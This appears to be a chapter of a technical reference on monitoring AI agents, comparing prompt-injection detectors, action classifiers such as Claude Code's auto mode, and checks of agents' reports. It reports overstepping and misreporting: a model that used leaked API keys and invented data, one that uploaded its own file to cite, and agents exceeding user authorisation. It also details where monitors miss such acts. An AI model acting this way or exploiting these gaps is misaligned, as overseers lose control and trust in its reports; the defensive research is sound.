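Training may also make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. If the system that grades the model's work can also see its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that gets good grades. OpenAI investigated cases where it had accidentally let the grader see the reasoning and did not detect a substantial effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that, because training is so extensive, an effect too small for OpenAI to detect could still do substantial damage.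 More recent OpenAI work, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studies both training and architecture, according to OpenAI's *Research and releases*.

### Comparing a model's state before and after it reads

A monitor can check activations when the text is uninformative. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do this. It defines task drift more narrowly than this reference does, as a departure from the user's instructions caused by instructions in outside text. In the bookkeeping example, its detector would look for the planted instruction in the supplier's file.

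It works as follows:

1. Software puts the user's request into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out.
2. The model processes the template without writing an answer. The software records the activations at the last token, in each of the layers through which the model passes the text.
3. The software adds the outside document to the request and repeats the process.
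4. It subtracts the first set of activations from the second.
5. A simple classifier, trained on examples with and without planted instructions, converts the difference into a score. The monitor flags the document if the score is above a threshold.

The subtraction lets the detector work without a list of permitted tasks. It uses the user's request as the baseline and checks whether the document has changed the model's state the way a new instruction would.

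The researchers built more than 500,000 examples, mostly from short encyclopedia passages, and planted extra instructions in some of them. They tested six open models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They measured success by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document with a planted instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best layer in every model scored at least 0.99, even though the test included types of instruction that were absent from training.

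A harder test checked whether the detector was merely reacting to questions. Some passages told the model to answer a question, while others contained the same question as a natural part of the text. On the smallest model, the detector scored 0.58 using one early layer, only slightly better than chance, but 0.997 using a deeper layer. It scored lower, at 0.934, on about 13,000 more varied examples that included long documents, code and tool use. Retraining it on similar data raised that score to 0.989.

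The activations were more useful than the model's own answer to the template. When the researchers let models write out the requests they had received, the models often gave generic replies such as "I will understand the context". The method also takes little compute, because the model only reads the text twice and doesn't write anything.

However, the detector responded about equally strongly whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction. An alarm therefore means the agent has probably read an instruction, and somebody still has to check what it did next. The detector would also be unlikely to flag the correction to invoice 112, since no document told the agent to make it. A high ROC AUC also doesn't give the false alarm rate at any given threshold, which matters a lot when nearly all documents are clean.

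Abdelnabi and colleagues did not know what the activations were capturing, but thought it might be the meaning of the new task or merely a change in the text's structure. They also did not test whether a detector trained on one version of a model works on another. The models are now old and the experiments did not involve long agent runs, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the method would work on a current agent.

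### Activation monitors in use

By 2026 OpenAI was using activations to monitor its own models. Its post *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* is about efficient monitors that it says help "detect and interrupt policy-violating behavior in real time". These monitors look for more than planted instructions. The 2024 detector compared two snapshots, but OpenAI's classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They pass anything suspicious to more expensive monitors that read the model's actions and reasoning.

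That constant inspection is practical because the model has already computed the activations. In research on detecting harmful requests, Anthropic found that simple activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state) matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model while adding almost no computation, though a classifier that small is a modest standard to match. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends combining a probe with a prompt about the monitoring task when spare computing power is available. The combination needed less training data and worked well on new kinds of data. The template in the 2024 detector is an early example of this approach.

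Developers have few real examples of drift with which to train a probe. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that probes trained on one to ten examples of the target behaviour did better on average when they were also trained on many normal examples, rather than an equal number. Adding examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse. The experiments used spam and honesty tasks, so the results may not hold for agents that exceed their instructions.

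A probe also gives a score without an explanation. The wholesaler couldn't tell from a score of 0.93 whether the agent was about to edit the ledger or had just read an oddly worded invoice. Researchers have begun training models to describe activations in text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread. The training rewards descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the activations. This does not guarantee that each description is true, so an auditor would still want other evidence.

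A business that rents a model over the internet usually can't use any of these methods, because it can't access the model's activations. It may not get the full chain of thought either. When Guan and colleagues ran their tests, outside developers could see only summaries of the reasoning from the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 models. The wholesaler can still log every tool call and its result, which would be enough to catch the ledger edits and the contradiction over invoice 57.

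## Checking each action against the assigned task

If the task is written down and every tool call is logged, software can check each call against the task before the call runs. A fixed rule does this at almost no cost. A judge model needs an extra model call for many of the agent's actions, and rerunning each step with the user's request hidden roughly doubles the cost. The more expensive methods aren't always more accurate, because the methods detect different kinds of departure from the task.

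### Fixed rules and allowlists

An allowlist specifies the actions an agent may take, and software blocks all others. The permitted actions in the wholesaler's written task can serve as the bookkeeping agent's allowlist. The check always gives the same result for the same action, and no text in a supplier's file can change it. This list would have prevented the agent from editing the entry for invoice 112, whatever it concluded about the swapped digits.

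The wholesaler can write such a list because the task is narrow. For more varied work, some systems have a language model choose the permitted tools after reading the request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. GPT-4o completed 66% of the tasks with the filter and 80% without it. With o3-mini and Llama 3.3, the filter blocked almost every tool and the agents completed 4%.

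A list can also allow too much. A rule that allows Python allows anything a Python script can do, including editing the ledger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands by June 2026. Many of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, so in practice they allowed almost everything.

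### Asking whether an action serves the request

A judge model can work from a request that nobody has turned into a list. An early version came from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, who proposed asking of each step "Does this serve the intended tasks?" instead of whether it is harmful. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from the user's messages and saves them as the user's goals.
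2. It does the same for every later message, including the agent's plans and tool calls and any directions in a tool's output.
3. It scores, from 0 to 1, how much each of these contributes to each goal, and software adds up the scores.
4. If the total for a tool call is zero, the system stops the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

Partial scores let the agent take preparatory steps. If the user asked for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly even though it books nothing. If the user asked the agent to email Alice and it starts an email to Bob, the call contributes nothing to the task, so the system stops it.

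In tests on AgentDojo with instructions planted in the tools' output, Task Shield reduced the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%. GPT-4o also completed four more of the 97 ordinary tasks with the check than without it, but with only one attempt at each task, the difference may be luck.

The scoring is lenient towards overeager agents because any total above zero passes. Correcting the ledger for invoice 112 resolves a mismatch, so a judge could easily decide it contributes to the goal. An agent that hits a login error and uses someone else's access token is also serving the user's goal. This method catches planted instructions more easily because they usually have nothing to do with the request. To catch an overeager agent, the judge also has to check whether the user allowed the action.

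Meta took a similar approach in AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of its open-source security software. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LlamaFirewall*. A judge model reads the agent's whole trajectory so far, including its reasoning, and assesses whether the agent is still pursuing the user's objective. The team tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated scenarios with smartphone-style apps, and half the scenarios contained planted instructions. With either of two Llama models as the judge, it caught over 80% of the cases where an instruction had diverted the agent, with a false alarm rate below 4%.

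AlignmentCheck raised more false alarms on AgentDojo. Chennabasappa and colleagues scanned recorded runs of ten models and counted a successful run as a failure if AlignmentCheck flagged it. The success rate without attacks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so AlignmentCheck had flagged about one in ten successful runs. It also slowed the agent considerably.

### Hiding the task and running the step again

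MELON tests what the agent is responding to. If a planted instruction has taken over, the agent's next tool call depends on the document it has read and hardly at all on the user's request. The agent should therefore make much the same call when the request is missing. The check has five steps:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual.
2. Software builds a second prompt containing everything the tools have returned so far. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
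3. The same model answers this second prompt, and the software saves any tool calls it makes.
4. The software describes each call in words, converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the real call is to every saved one.
5. If any similarity exceeds 0.8 (identical calls score 1), it ends the run before the real call executes.

Suppose a supplier's file contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The bookkeeping agent tries to change them in both runs, and the match triggers the alarm. A ledger search for invoice 57 appears only in the real run, so it doesn't trigger the alarm.

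The software saves tool calls from earlier steps because a diverted agent may finish the user's work before following the planted instruction, while the rerun follows it immediately. It compares only tool calls because the wording of the agent's messages varies from run to run. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead, 17% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, up from about 1%.

MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these requests are real security risks, but the users still didn't get what they asked for. Jia and colleagues treat a to-do list as a legitimate source of subtasks when the user has asked the agent to complete it.

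The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the planted instruction affected only what the agent wrote, for example by making it recommend an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten, the agent reused information it already had in the real run but looked it up again in the rerun. In the other eight, the agent made up information or tools.

The paper gives a mathematical limit on false alarms for a version that averages the results of reruns with many neutral prompts. If harmless steps have an average similarity score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm with n prompts is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the formula gives about 0.03% (the paper prints 0.018%). The formula assumes that errors are independent across reruns, which is probably false because all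 the reruns use the same model and read the same documents. A hundred reruns per step would also be far too expensive for most uses.

The three AgentDojo tests used the same kind of planted instruction, but differed in their agents and scoring:

| Method | Agent | Successful attacks, before and after adding the check | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
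| AlignmentCheck | Recorded runs of ten models | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 51.0% → 1.0% | 80.4% → 68.0% |

Some newer models resist planted instructions without any of these checks. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on current agents. On average, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time with no extra safeguards, and never with Claude Code's auto mode on. So few attacks succeeded without auto mode that this result is weak evidence of how much auto mode helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time when a separate reviewer checked its actions.

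MELON uses the most compute of the three methods, but it would also miss the correction to invoice 112, the kind of mistake the bookkeeping agent is most likely to make. When MELON hides the request, the agent has no reason to match invoices to payments, so the edit appears only in the real run and passes as legitimate.

### How auto mode decides

To catch overeager actions, Claude Code's auto mode uses the classifier described earlier instead of asking the user for permission. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. In the March 2026 design described by Anthropic, each action falls into one of three tiers:

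1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check. So do actions covered by a user's own narrow rules, but auto mode ignores broad rules such as the one that allows Python.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of each file).
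3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier has two stages. The first outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same input and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second seldom runs.

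The prompt tells the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It first compares the action with more than 20 default rules on what to block. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, accessing untrusted systems and making changes that affect other people. It then checks for exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists, and finally considers what the user authorised.

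This last step distinguishes auto mode from a relevance check. The classifier has to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a fix. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched for the job and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Auto mode should block that, because the job might have belonged to someone else. In August, a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

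A clear instruction from the user strongly influences whether auto mode allows a call. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access such defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call it tested when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. Anthropic has added categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

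The rules also change. The March defaults blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares. Anthropic's current documentation allows this for the project the agent is working in, so the same action could be a violation in one evaluation and acceptable in the next.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a comparable system for OpenAI's Codex. A separate agent approves or denies any action that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex normally works. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. It doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so if the wholesaler kept the ledger there, Codex could edit it without review.

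### Handoffs and blocked actions

Delegation complicates any check based on the user's words. In a subagent's run, the main agent's instructions appear where the user's message would normally be. If the bookkeeping agent told a subagent to edit the ledger, a classifier given only that run would treat the edits as the user's request.

Auto mode checks each delegated task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. Auto mode can refuse the delegation at this point. It checks again when the subagent finishes, reading the full history of the subagent's actions, because a planted instruction may have diverted the subagent from its task. If the second check finds a problem, the system attaches a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent. Anthropic published no separate error rates for these two checks, so it is unclear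 how many bad handoffs they catch.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

A false alarm therefore causes fairly little disruption, since the agent usually just tries something else. At auto mode's measured false alarm rate of 0.4%, the bookkeeping agent would face about four mistaken blocks per run. But the agent has to distinguish a safer method from another route to the same forbidden result, which the Medicare agent failed to do, so the monitor has to check the next attempt just as carefully.

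### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the two stages on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to about 40. It couldn't reduce the misses, because it reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it added some misses by clearing correct flags. The miss rates on overeager actions are rough because they come from only 52 cases, but the larger set shows the same pattern.

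In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. One user asked an agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

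The mistake is easy to make because a user who wants a result has nearly always said something related to it. The classifier has to decide whether the user's words cover the specific action, its target and its consequences.

### Three calls from the bookkeeping agent

Suppose the wholesaler's ledger is an online database, so that edits to it reach the classifier. The agent sends a command to change the payment for invoice 112 from $4,810 to $4,180. The first stage flags the command. The second stage finds that the agent was instructed to change nothing, and blocks the edit. The agent reads the reason and adds invoice 112 to its list of mismatches, as it should have done at first.

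Later the agent tries to save a new version of its list to the wholesaler's shared drive, replacing a draft from an hour before. The first stage flags the overwrite. The second stage applies "change nothing" to every existing file and blocks the save. This is a false alarm, because the draft was the agent's own work. The agent saves the list under a new name, and the wholesaler ends up with two versions.

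In the missed case, the agent asks whether it may make the suppliers' names consistent in its list, and the wholesaler replies, "Yes, fix the names." An hour later, the agent corrects a supplier's name in the ledger. The first stage flags this edit, but the second treats the reply as permission. The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages, including the question that shows the wholesaler agreed only to changes in the list. Showing it those messages would help here, but would also expose it to the agent's excuses.

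### Easier and harder tests of auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It had planted one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions, and auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Auto mode had caught 83% of the overeager actions in March, but the two figures don't show that it improved.

The August commands were obviously dangerous, and no agent had proposed them while trying to help the user. The session probably contained little that could be mistaken for permission. The March actions came from agents that were solving a user's problem, so the classifier had to work out what the user had agreed to, which was its weakest area. Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August. The August study gave no false alarm rate, and a classifier would have scored higher on it simply by blocking more actions.

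*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder test, made up of 128 requests for technical maintenance work in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the cause was the second tier, which covers edits to project files. These edits made up 37% of the actions, and the classifier never checked them. Agents often made them during cleanup tasks, when the command they would normally have used was unavailable. If the wholesaler kept the ledger as a spreadsheet in the project folder, auto mode would let the agent edit it without any check.

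Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier also missed 70% of the violations and flagged 32% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two studies used very different requests. Their own requests were deliberately ambiguous, and they had to decide what each one authorised. The results also predate the changes Anthropic made over the summer. They suggest that vague requests are risky, but they are a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

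Stating permissions clearly also makes the agent less likely to exceed them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consented to. Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions when the prompt included that statement, but took them in 17.1% of cases when it was missing. If the wholesaler writes down the limits, the monitor will have fewer out-of-scope actions to catch.

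### Judging a command by its effects

A monitor that perfectly understands what the agent is permitted to do can still misjudge a command whose effects don't appear in its text. The auto mode classifier can read a script the agent has just written, but it doesn't see the contents of one that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes temporary build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code.

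The Caper system runs an agent's command before judging whether it fits the user's request. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network, runs the command and records what happens. A judge model then reads a short report of the effects alongside the request. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the copy and tells the agent why.

To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A judge that reads only the text cannot tell the two versions apart unless the agent inspects the tool first.

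With no check, harm occurred in 72% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 63% with auto mode and 8% with Caper. Caper blocked one of the 102 safe twins. Without the report of effects, the same judge blocked 62% of them. Using a model to predict the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the judge still blocked just as many safe twins.

Caper's lead was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks. Harm occurred in 19.7% of them with no check, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues ran each task once. They also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the auto mode figures aren't the error rates of the product Anthropic sells.

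Compared with reading the text, the check raised model fees only slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019 per task, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed. The main limit is that the system can only undo what happens inside the copy. The wholesaler could test a bulk import on a copy of the ledger before allowing it on the real one, but it couldn't test sending an email to a supplier this way.

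Anthropic has moved a little in this direction. Before the agent sends anything to a code repository, the classifier now receives information on whether the repository is public. It also receives information on which unsaved work a command might discard. Anthropic reports that after these and related changes, the classifier missed 7% of attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, down from 12%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic couldn't have adjusted the classifier to fit those.

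### When every step is acceptable

All these methods can approve every action in a run that strays from the assigned task. For example, the bookkeeping agent slowly drifts from a supplier's contact file to old correspondence and then to staff records. A judge can approve reading the correspondence because it helps explain a late payment, and then approve reading the staff records because they help explain the correspondence. Each approval is reasonable, but the judge is comparing the new step with the previous one instead of with the wholesaler's task, which never included explaining late payments.

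Giving partial credit for preparatory steps, as Task Shield does, makes this more likely. Codex's reviewer may have a similar weakness, since OpenAI says it receives the planned action and "recent context". If that context is mostly the agent's detour, the next step in the detour will look normal.

A run can also fail because the agent leaves work undone, which checks on individual actions can't detect. Suppose the agent matches 60 of 200 invoices, then uses its remaining calls to improve the layout of its list. Every call passes because the agent is allowed to save the list, but 140 invoices remain unchecked.

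Catching either problem requires judging the run as a whole. For the unmatched invoices, a count is enough, because the list should cover about 100 invoices after 500 calls. For the detour, a monitor can stop every hundred calls or so and compare everything the agent has opened with the original request. AlignmentCheck reads the whole trajectory and could in principle do this, but its tests used planted instructions, which usually cause a sudden change of direction. The tests don't show whether it would detect an agent that reached the staff records gradually, through steps that each seemed reasonable.

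## Checking an agent against itself

A monitor that checks an agent's actions against its task can still miss a false report about those actions. In May 2026 OpenAI discovered a run in which one of its models took an unauthorised action and made a false report. The model was answering a routine question about earnings figures in a California county, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that it tried to sign up for disposable email accounts, searched public code repositories for leaked API keys (codes that let software use a service), and used one it found. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented some and presented them as data from the requested source.

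A check against the task could have flagged the use of the key, but to catch the invented figures, a monitor would have to compare the model's answer with the tool results in the log. It wouldn't need to know the true figures, because if no result from that source contained the numbers in the answer, the model didn't get them from that source.

### Comparing the report with the log

One way to run this check has four steps:

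1. A judge model lists the factual claims in the agent's final report.
2. For each claim, it works out what the log would contain if the claim were true.
3. Software searches the tool calls and their results for that evidence, and ignores the agent's own messages.
4. The monitor marks each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.

For the bookkeeping agent, the results might look like this:

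| Claim in the final report | Evidence the log should contain | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked all 200 invoices" | A successful read of every invoice | Successful reads of 187 invoices |
| "I changed nothing" | No successful write except to the list | An edit to the entry for invoice 112 |
| "Invoice 57 is unpaid" | A ledger search that finds no payment | A search result showing full payment |
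| "The mismatches total $23,460" | Amounts that add up to $23,460 | Amounts that add up to $23,460 |

The monitor can't check the last claim just by searching for matching text, because the agent calculated the total itself and the number may not appear in any tool result. The monitor has to repeat the sum.

Coding agents often report that all tests pass. To verify this, the monitor has to find the command that ran the tests, check its result, and confirm that the agent ran every test and didn't edit the code afterwards. If the agent did edit the code, the result applies to an earlier version. Test programs usually output the number of passes and failures, so software can do most of this check without a judge model.

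False alarms usually occur when the evidence is in an unexpected place. The bookkeeping agent might export the whole ledger once instead of searching it 200 times, and a monitor that counted searches would wrongly flag it for skipping most of the work. A subagent might have run the tests and recorded them in its own log. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm when evidence contradicts a claim, but question the agent or search other logs when evidence is only missing.

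An agent can also create the evidence for its own claim. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a user asked a model for the names and IDs of lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. The model found the correct answer with Python but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that without telling the user. A check that only confirmed that the page existed and contained the answer would have passed this citation. The monitor also has to trace where the page came from and exclude anything the agent wrote as evidence.

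The agent's notes are no better as evidence. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries during training, some of its notes contained instructions to invent missing data and cover up mismatches between versions of source material. If the log includes a hash of each file the agent read, a monitor can detect such a mismatch by comparing the version the agent read with the one it cites.

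Sometimes the agent's messages contradict one another. OpenAI describes an assistant that repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work that way. The user waited several hours before the assistant contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted it couldn't do the work. A monitor that read only the messages would have found the contradiction at the end, while one that also checked for activity after the first promise could have found the problem within minutes.

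Comparing the report with the log can't reveal an error in a source that the agent quoted accurately. It also can't verify claims about things the log doesn't record, such as "I considered the alternatives carefully".

### Asking the same question again

Some claims are judgements that no tool result can confirm. For example, if invoice 143 has a smudged reference number, the agent has to work out which payment settled it. A monitor can have the model answer several times from the same evidence and check whether the answers agree.

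Manakul, Liusie and Gales popularised this approach in 2023 with *SelfCheckGPT*, which they designed for written text. They reasoned that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned, while details it invents will vary. They had GPT-3 write short biographies, sampled further versions of each, and scored every sentence by how well the other versions supported it. Sentences with little support were more likely to be false. But an agent that is usually right would be a much harder test, because about 73% of the sentences in this one contained an inaccuracy, so a monitor that flagged everything would have had a precision of 73%.

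Semantic entropy expresses the disagreement as a number. Entropy measures how spread out a set of outcomes is, and the semantic version first groups answers that mean the same thing. Without grouping, the measure can overestimate uncertainty, as *UProp* (2025), a paper on how uncertainty passes from one agent decision to the next, points out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues brought the method to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024. Its simplest version works as follows:

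1. The model answers the same question several times, with the usual randomness in its sampling.
2. A language model groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Software calculates p, the share of answers in each group.
4. It computes the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum covers all the groups.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent answers the question about invoice 143 ten times. It names the payment of 3 March seven times and the payment of 10 March twice, and answers once that the invoice is unpaid. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten answers that all named the payment of 3 March in different words would give the same result if the software treated each wording as a separate answer.

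Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average ROC AUC was 0.79, which is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one when one of each is picked at random. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69. The improvement is useful, but the wrong answer still scores lower in about one in five such pairs.

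The grouping can introduce errors. A language model might put "the payment was $4,180" and "the payment was $4,810" in the same group because the sentences look almost identical. For amounts, dates and invoice numbers, software should extract the values and compare them exactly.

Resampling is also expensive. Ten answers for each of 200 invoices would add 2,000 model calls to a run with about 1,000 tool calls. The wholesaler could save money by resampling only the invoices on the list of mismatches, but then the check would miss invoices that the agent had wrongly marked as matched.

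### Errors that don't vary

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. This would probably happen with the single $600 payment for invoices 88 and 89. If something in the files makes 89 look slightly more likely, the agent may choose it every time.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates this with five sampled answers that are all wrong in the same way and get a semantic entropy of zero. It explains that entropy reflects how likely an answer is compared with the model's other possible answers, not how likely it is to be true. The paper proposes a measure based on the raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities. Like an activation probe, this measure requires access to the model's internals.

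Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details of the sampling. They did not claim to detect errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a false fact in training.

A monitor can try to expose an error that the agent keeps repeating by rewording the question, reordering the payments, or removing the agent's earlier answer from the context so that the agent can't copy it. It could also ask a different model, although different models can make the same mistake. None of this will help with invoices 88 and 89, which only the supplier can settle.

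Agreement between samples also doesn't show that an agent is staying within its assigned task. If the bookkeeping agent decides to correct the entry for invoice 112 in all ten samples, its entropy is zero even though it has drifted every time.

### What happens in agent runs

Recent studies of agents give reasons to be cautious about these scores, although they mostly tested related measures that need less computation than semantic entropy. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured token entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Token entropy requires only one run, but *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) explains that it can be high simply because there are several ways to word the same thing.

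In *AlphaDiana*, the link between entropy and error depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. When the model answered directly or used a harness called OpenCode, many wrong runs were long and had low entropy. With another harness, ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones. A monitor that treated high entropy as a warning would therefore have worked with ZeroClaw but missed many wrong runs with OpenCode.

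The relationship also depended on the number of tool calls in a run. In tests of the model Gemma-4-31B-IT on questions that include images, entropy in wrong OpenCode runs was highest at about four calls. Among runs with six or more calls, the correct ones had higher entropy than the wrong ones. With a third harness, OpenClaw, entropy was highest in runs with a single call and lower in runs with more, and this pattern was much the same for right and wrong answers. An entropy threshold set for one harness and run length may therefore be useless for another.

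A monitor can also ask the agent how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, so a monitor should check early and late confidence separately.

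Even if an agent's confidence at each step were reliable, it wouldn't be enough to judge the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence in each, and is right 90% of the time at every step. If the errors always occur together, 90% of runs are free of errors. If the errors are independent, about 35% are (0.9¹⁰). If every run contains exactly one error, none are. The confidence at each step is equally accurate in all three cases. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run were linked, so multiplying the step probabilities would give the wrong answer.

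In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task. They found that calibration (whether, for example, an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time) had improved noticeably in recent models. They also measured whether agents were more confident when they had succeeded than when they had failed. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, recent models were not noticeably better at this, and some of the newest were worse.

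The two measures can diverge. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the wholesaler decide which runs to review.

### Testing whether the answers fit together

A monitor can ask related questions whose answers constrain one another, instead of repeating one question. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested this as a way to find errors in systems that might be better than any available human judge. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

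The wholesaler could set similar checks for the bookkeeping agent:

- The matched and mismatched invoices must add up to 200.
- The number of invoices unpaid for more than 60 days can't exceed the number unpaid for more than 30.
- "Has the firm paid invoice 57 in full?" and "Does the firm still owe anything on invoice 57?" must have opposite answers.
- The agent can't use the same $600 payment to settle two separate $600 invoices.

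The last rule can catch an error that the agent makes every time, which resampling would miss. Suppose the agent always marks both invoices 88 and 89 as paid. The entropy is zero for each invoice, but the two answers conflict because the ledger shows only one payment. The rule would not catch the original error over these invoices, because the answers in that case are consistent with each other.

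Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to probabilities in 2024, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the bookkeeping agent gave a 70% chance that invoice 57 was paid and a 50% chance that it was unpaid, it should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the invoice is paid, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it isn't. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1 in either case, losing 20 cents. An inconsistency of one percentage point would lose only one cent, so the measure distinguishes rounding errors from serious conflicts.

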